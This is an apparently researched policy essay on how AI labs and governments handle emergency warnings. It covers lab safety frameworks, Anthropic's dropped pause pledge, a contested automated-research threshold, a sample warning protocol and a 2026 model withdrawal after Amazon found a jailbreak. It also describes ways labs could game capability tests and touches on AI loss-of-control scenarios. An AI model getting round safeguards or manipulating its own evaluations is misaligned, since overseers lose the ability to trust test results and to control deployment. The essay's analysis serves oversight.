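| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose much more risk, from misalignment or automated research, than models it has already reported on | The public, with redactions | Within 30 days | Yes, with its board's approval |
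| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattack or self-improvement | Internal advisers and executives; the public when a model comes out | No deadline for alerting outsiders | Yes, and it may relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | A model reaches a "critical capability level"; earlier tests give advance notice | Internal committees; governments, as an aim, if the public faces a serious risk that safeguards don't cover | No deadline | Yes |

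None of these would work well for the grid warning. Anthropic's 30-day period is twice the time the official has, and it starts only when Anthropic makes its determination. The rule might not apply at all, because the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not cyberattack. OpenAI's framework covers cyberattack, but reaching the threshold requires the company to add safeguards rather than raise an alarm.

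Anthropic comes closest to promising an alert about new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop them, the company would identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them. It set no deadline for doing so.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic wrote in its original 2023 policy that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described the 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

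Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy always had an exception to its commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces the exception to a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The policy's second version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. This was about as close as the policy came to requiring an emergency warning.

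Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned the more demanding future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. In return, it promised a public report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it doesn't. Anthropic judges whether either condition holds.

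Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Because Anthropic was itself uncertain, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could trigger a pause.

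Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy was more critical, arguing that the old text had read as unconditional. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought it was better to break a commitment openly than to break it silently later. Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively but came to a similar view.

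Honesty about the change helps Anthropic's reputation, but a pause required by a published rule would have been hard to dismiss as a publicity stunt. Now any pause is a choice, and listeners have to ask why Anthropic chose that moment. The six-week delay announced in November has this weakness. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Anthropic itself will judge whether it has made enough progress by January to end the delay.

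#### How often the rule changes

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, including five times between February and July 2026. It can publish a new version as late as the day that version takes effect. In 2024 Anthropic admitted finishing a round of tests three days late, and the next version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders its ASL-3 security had to protect against, eight days before it first released a model under those safeguards. Version 3.0 took effect on the day staff began using Mythos Preview.

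Each of these changes has an innocent explanation. Anthropic said that the longer interval would prevent rushed testing and that the excluded insiders added little to the risks. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year. Some revisions also made the policy stricter. In April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But when a company can change a rule overnight, outsiders can't tell whether it is fixing a mistake or serving its own interests. A waiting period of a few months before changes take effect would remove much of that doubt.

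### The threshold Anthropic crossed in November

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has already been tested. The company counts it as met if AI could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if the company sees or expects AI progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Anthropic reworded this definition in April and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

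Outside reviewers had trouble with it too. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey it cited was weak evidence. In August, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

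*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold hadn't been crossed by July. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) disagreed about November, judging from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the review. Astronomers would at least agree that a figure was 0.98 per cent, even if they disagreed about whether that was close enough to 1 per cent to justify a notice.

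In a revised prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the determination rested on the models the company expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A good reason to allow this is that by the time test results show an acceleration, the research behind it is already finished.

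But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up.

So Anthropic's rule did produce a public statement, and fairly quickly, but in a document written for investors nine days before the company's shares were listed. That helps credibility in one way, since a company can be sued over a false statement in a prospectus. But nobody reading it had a duty to respond, and meeting the threshold doesn't require a pause. At this point, Anthropic mainly plans to keep better records of its AI development, do more security research and run more tests of its models' behaviour. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), it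 was also still working on a policy about the speed of research, which it planned to finish by 15 January 2027. That deadline was about two months after it crossed the threshold.

### A register of plans

Mengesha proposes a *Scenario Response Registry* to address who does what after an alarm. A public authority would keep a library of possible emergencies, chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. Labs, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a dated plan for every emergency that concerned them, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and run exercises. It could keep sensitive plans confidential.

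For the grid warning, the registry would replace some guesswork with facts. Electricity companies would already have filed their eleven-week repair estimate, and the government would have had time to question it. The registry would also reveal conflicting plans, for example if a lab expects the government to test its model within a week but the government has set aside a month.

Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or government contracts. Participants might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The $1 billion forfeit for a false grid warning would penalize the opposite mistake. With only the bond, a lab would warn too readily, and with only the forfeit it would wait too long, so a sensible scheme would probably need both.

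Mengesha acknowledges several ways the registry could fail. Organisations may file impressive plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out. Companies might lobby the panel to leave out awkward scenarios, and officials might add scenarios to expand their own powers. Regular exercises would catch some empty plans, but wouldn't reveal whether a company would give up revenue in an actual emergency.

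### Gaming the trigger, and too many alarms

A narrow test would avoid much of the argument over automated research, because people can count how many times out of ten a model took over a simulated grid. But narrow tests go out of date, and in 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance partly for that reason. A protocol could name the test for the coming year and let an outside body replace it every January.

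A lab could still manipulate a narrow test. It could avoid an alarm by postponing the test or withholding the strongest version of its model, or cause one by repeating the test until a safe model looked dangerous by chance. Outsiders can prevent this by running the test a set number of times on a fixed schedule and publishing every result.

An automatic alarm may also go off too often. Mengesha warns that false positives damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules. Suppose four labs each build six models a year, and each model takes five tests with a 2 per cent false-alarm rate. That makes 120 tests and 2.4 false alarms a year, enough for people to start ignoring them. If an independent tester has to confirm each alarm before the public hears it, and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the false ones, the public will hear a false alarm about once in eight years. But the tester will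 also sometimes fail to confirm a real danger. The asteroid network similarly has a low threshold for telling specialists to look harder and a higher one for planning on the ground.

### A protocol for the invented case

This protocol for the grid warning is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

1. Before any emergency, the government and the main labs publish the test, which is an attack on a named copy of a grid's control systems. Government testers run it ten times on every new model within a week of its first internal use, and three successes count as an alarm. Changes to the rule take effect after 90 days and never apply to a model already in testing.
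2. When a model reaches three successes, the lab has 24 hours to send its evidence to a named official. It must also preserve the model and hold back its release. Its executives can't veto any of this.
3. By day 7, a second team that already knows the lab's earlier models repeats the test with the safeguards switched off. It also tests the rivals' newest models.
4. Meanwhile, electricity companies update the repair plans they filed earlier and order parts, but don't yet shut anything down.
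5. By day 14, the government either orders the repairs or publishes its reasons for refusing, much like the European "act or explain" rule. The government issues any public warning, with a probability and a list of what the testers couldn't confirm. If it restricts a rival's model, the lab's own stays unreleased for just as long.
6. Every four weeks the second team reviews the warning, and it announces an all-clear if the finding fails or the repairs are finished. After a year it publishes what happened, including the results of repeating the attack on unrepaired copies.

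A threshold of three successes in ten attempts may be too low. In May 2026, a version of Mythos reached it on the AI Security Institute's industrial simulation, which had no active defenders. If that simulation had been the named test, this result would have triggered the warning, whether or not the model could have taken over a real grid. Adding realistic defences to the simulation would make the warning more meaningful, though someone would have to keep those defences up to date.

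The protocol also depends on rivals joining it. If the rival in the invented case had stayed out, the second team could confirm by day 7 what the lab's model can do, but the official would still rely on the lab's guess that the rival was three months behind.

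## What makes a government act on a lab's warning?

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, three days after their release. Officials acted within hours on a warning from Amazon and rejected Anthropic's assurance that the problem was minor. A government can therefore act quickly on a disputed AI warning, but it might not do the same for a lab's own emergency warning, because no law requires it to and governments have often failed to act on other kinds of warnings.

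### Why officials ignore warnings

In *Warning about war*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2020) examined how three Western governments and three international organisations handled warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. They argue in their concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, that earlier researchers had counted too many reports as warnings. Most analysts hadn't made clear that they were warning anyone, or had hedged so heavily that a busy reader could miss it, even though people often say after a war that leaders ignored clear warnings.

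Whether a government acts on a warning depends heavily on who gives it. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, explains that senior officials constantly hear warnings, usually with a request for money attached, so they look for what the warner stands to gain. The most effective warners had a good record, shared the officials' broad political outlook and already had their personal trust. Some also took professional risks, as Mukesh Kapila, a senior UN official in Sudan, did when he went on BBC radio in 2004 to warn about Darfur.

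Meyer also found that officials respond better to a warning that includes something they can do today, ideally with several options. Imperial College's COVID-19 model was influential partly because it showed how deaths might change under different policies. But people who propose something politically unthinkable can lose credibility, and British officials at first thought lockdowns were unthinkable. A lab that asked for repairs to the grid would persuade officials more easily than one that asked for a halt to all AI training.

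A warning's timing affects whether governments act and what they can still do. Meyer writes that governments acted early to prevent ethnic conflict in Macedonia in 2001 partly because they had just learned from Kosovo. A warning can also come too late for the best remedy. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes only a few. Governments can watch a small number of huge data centres, but once people have copied a dangerous model, they would have to watch far more computers. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to stop AI development, but the point about copies also applies to much milder policies. In the grid case, if the rival released its model for anyone to download, officials could not recall it.

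Officials also worry about overreacting. According to Meyer, when COVID-19 arrived, many still remembered the accusation that Britain had overreacted to swine flu in 2009, which he offers as one possible reason for the slow response. Ordering unnecessary repairs visibly wastes money, whereas an official who ignores a vague warning can blame its vagueness.

This research is a limited guide to AI. It covers only four conflicts, and the people who warned about them were mostly diplomats, analysts, journalists and aid workers. None of them sold the weapons involved, whereas an AI lab would be warning about its own product.

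### Where a lab can send a warning

President Trump signed executive order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The process is voluntary, and the order explicitly creates no compulsory licensing. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a lab with an alarming result in biology would have to use another channel.

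Officials finished the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that nobody knows what happens if the 30 days run out before testing ends, or if the lab and the government disagree about the result.

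The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse through which AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate software repairs. This would help with the grid warning, though it too is voluntary. CISA, which would do much of the work, has lost a third of its staff under this administration.

State and European laws do impose duties, but on the labs:

| Channel | What the lab reports | Deadline for the lab | Must the government respond? |
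|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409 | Whatever it chooses to share | None | No |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's emergency office must review the report but needn't act on it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | No deadline to act |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, with the shortest for major disruption of critical infrastructure | The European Commission may investigate or restrict a model, but needn't |

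Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two state laws but also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

These incident rules mostly wouldn't cover the grid warning. They apply to harm that has already happened, or to a model that has deceived its developer or got out of control, whereas a successful attack on a simulated grid is a test result. California requires large developers to summarise their assessments of risks from internal use, but normally only every three months. The EU has something closer to an alarm. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert about a model, but the Commission can decide to do nothing.

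The state duties may not last either. In June, members of Congress from both parties circulated a draft bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### The June withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and that the administration gave Anthropic an ultimatum that Friday.

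The two sides disagree about what followed. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) quotes a senior White House official describing export controls as a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us". Someone close to Anthropic denied that there had been any begging and said the company got a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. According to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that Amodei had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it.

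The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to its models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks.

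On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman announced the restriction as "bad news". The Center for American Progress dates the approval for a broad launch to 8 July.

#### What moved the officials?

The immediate evidence was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials felt this was "proof", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. One official said the NSA had verified the findings, according to We Got This Covered, an entertainment site relaying Politico's reporting.

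Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but denied that it mattered. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It also distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one kind of behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock nearly everything and which nobody had found for Fable.

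Both sides could have been right about the facts. The NSA could confirm that Amazon's method worked without showing that the method made anyone more dangerous. To show that, officials would have had to try the same tasks on other models, and they had little time. They may also have reasoned that if Amazon had found one weakness within three days, others would soon find more serious ones. Anthropic itself had said that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

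Amazon also had the kind of standing that Meyer describes. Its chief executive could get the treasury secretary on the phone, and it was one of Anthropic's largest investors, so its warning seemed to go against its own interest. (Amazon also builds competing models, which makes that less clear.)

Anthropic's own warnings also played a part. After the company announced Mythos Preview in April, Bessent worried about what it could do to banks. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, took his concerns seriously, which helped reopen contact with Anthropic. The Brennan Center counts Mythos among the reasons for the June order. In this case, the government responded to a specific finding passed on by a cabinet member who cared about its effect on his own department.

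In June, Anthropic's warnings worked against it. Officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of its technology to those of a nuclear bomb, and the senior White House official told Politico that they were baffled when he wouldn't take the model down over a known flaw.

The rule for acting on a doubtful warning helps explain their reaction. Suppose, using invented figures, that withdrawing Fable would cost Anthropic and its customers $2 billion, and that officials, taking the comparison with a bomb literally, feared a loss of $1 trillion. If the withdrawal would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile when the probability of the loss is above 0.2 per cent. But if attackers could do nearly everything with other models, withdrawing Fable might prevent only 1 per cent of the loss, and the threshold rises to 20 per cent. Amodei had spent years telling people how large the loss could be. In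 June he argued that the withdrawal would prevent hardly any of it, which was much harder to explain in an afternoon.

The action was also easy for the government. The Commerce Department already had a legal tool it thought it could use, the department didn't need anyone's consent, and Anthropic and its customers bore most of the cost. Repairing the grid would require many companies to cooperate and someone to pay $5 billion.

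#### Was it politics?

The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months. In February the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract limits on using Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. Sacks had long accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win favourable rules, but he denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the withdrawal, according to Fortune (2026).

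It is reasonable to suspect that the government acted out of dislike for Anthropic rather than concern about safety. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, many models could do what Amazon had shown, but the government withdrew only Anthropic's. The government's letter didn't explain the danger. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

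Officials also gave more than one reason for the controls. According to Transformer, one told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. Semafor's sources were worried about Chinese access. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for damaging trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). These reasons are compatible, but each implies a different condition for lifting the controls.

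The government's treatment of GPT-5.6 counts against a purely political explanation, because OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration. The quick settlement also counts against it, since officials who wanted to destroy Anthropic could have kept the controls in place. But the government made a request to OpenAI before its launch and gave Anthropic an order after its launch, and it may have restricted OpenAI partly to look consistent. The most likely explanation is that Amazon's report genuinely alarmed officials, and that their bad relationship with Anthropic made them less willing to believe its reply. Even the Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the administration, acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate.

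### Will labs warn less now?

A lab's lawyers could easily conclude from the events of June that it should tell the government as little as possible. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when its most valuable product became unavailable within an afternoon. A lab might also stop describing its models in frightening terms so that officials don't quote those descriptions against it.

However, the government didn't punish Anthropic for reporting a danger, because Amazon reported it and officials objected to how Anthropic responded. A lab that hides a flaw now risks a customer or rival finding it and telling the government first, which is a reason to report it early. Anthropic and OpenAI later disclosed the weaknesses that led to the December encryption warnings, but those disclosures didn't put any of their models at risk of withdrawal, so they are only weak evidence that labs would report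 a dangerous model.

Uncertainty about how the government will respond may discourage a lab from issuing a warning more than the severity of the response does. In late June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a lab had to do to get a powerful model approved. A lab considering a warning can't tell whether it will get help with repairs, a request to delay or a ban. An honest lab would have much less to fear if officials promised to give any lab that reported its own model a fixed period to fix it, and to test rivals' models in the same way.

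Anthropic has proposed part of such a rule. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on added capability. An agreed scale would have given both sides a better basis for their argument in June, but officials would be unwise to let the labs write it alone.

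The events of June also made false warnings more tempting. The lab in the grid case wants the government to examine a rival's model, and it now knows that the government can remove a model from the market within hours, so officials should be more suspicious of such a request than before.

### Plans for an emergency

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagined a lab whose worried employees don't know which official to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. They recommended a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, regular interviews with lab employees, government auditors inside the companies, a federal unit that would alert national security advisers, and regular drills. The auditors would help most with the grid warning, because they would already know the model.

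*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests delivering warnings quickly by copying CRITIC, a system the United States set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In 1979, any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the NSA could send it on. The message went to every recipient at once and overrode less urgent traffic.

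Hastings-Woodhouse designed her AI version of CRITIC for an AI project run by the government, so a private lab would need an official willing to write the message. The system would help warnings reach senior officials, but Amazon's warning in June had already reached the cabinet by telephone. Officials needed a fast way to check it, so the system would be more useful if every message also triggered government testing.

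In 2025 the research organisation RAND published a plan for incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that such plans cover too few kinds of emergency. Governments often prepare for one disaster and then face a different one. Britain prepared for influenza, which topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020, and did not anticipate that people would spread COVID-19 without symptoms.

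Their alternative starts with what a government must be able to do, such as shutting down a model running on rented computers. They choose scenarios that differ as much as possible rather than the most likely ones. For each kind of threat, they take three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone caused the crisis on purpose, and write a scenario for each of the eight combinations. Then they judge whether each capability would help, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it.

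In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 capabilities. Officials could use few of them in time without preparing beforehand. Existing institutions could handle some of the work in cyber and biological emergencies, but rated worse in scenarios where people lose control of an AI. In some of those scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a single gap could ruin the response. The researchers made the ratings themselves, with at most two people judging each capability, and they call the numbers illustrative.

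One study found that the ability to mobilise institutions and the ability to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the strategies it tested. If larger studies confirm this, a government could start building both before deciding whether it believes the labs.

### How an American warning sounds abroad

On 12 September, after senators from both parties had expressed alarm about AI, Amodei published his first essay calling for a slowdown. China's government dismissed such calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. The essay made this easy because it warned that America and everyone else would be in serious danger if China got ahead. A reader in Beijing could fairly conclude that Amodei wanted China to slow down and stay behind.

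Trump also rejected a slowdown, because he thought it would let China catch up. He told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins." If the American president won't act on an American company's warning, Chinese officials have little reason to treat it as urgent.

China was responding to a general statement of risk tied to a political programme, and it might treat a specific finding differently. If an American lab showed that its model could seize control of a common type of industrial equipment, Chinese engineers could test their own equipment without having to trust the lab. But the lab would have to reveal enough detail for them to run the test, and the same detail would help an attacker. The American government might also forbid the disclosure, since the export controls in June barred foreigners from even using the model.

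Allied governments would also have trouble checking a lab's warning. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the wording of the June order would have shut out its British staff along with everyone else. Allies don't always believe warnings they can't check. In early 2022 American and British officials warned publicly that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and many German politicians were still surprised when it did.

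Wasil and colleagues recommend unofficial talks between countries and a fast channel for passing on news of an AI emergency. The hotline to China that Amodei supports would provide that fast channel. It would work better if both sides had already used it for small incidents, and if the first serious American warning came with an offer to restrict American models as well.
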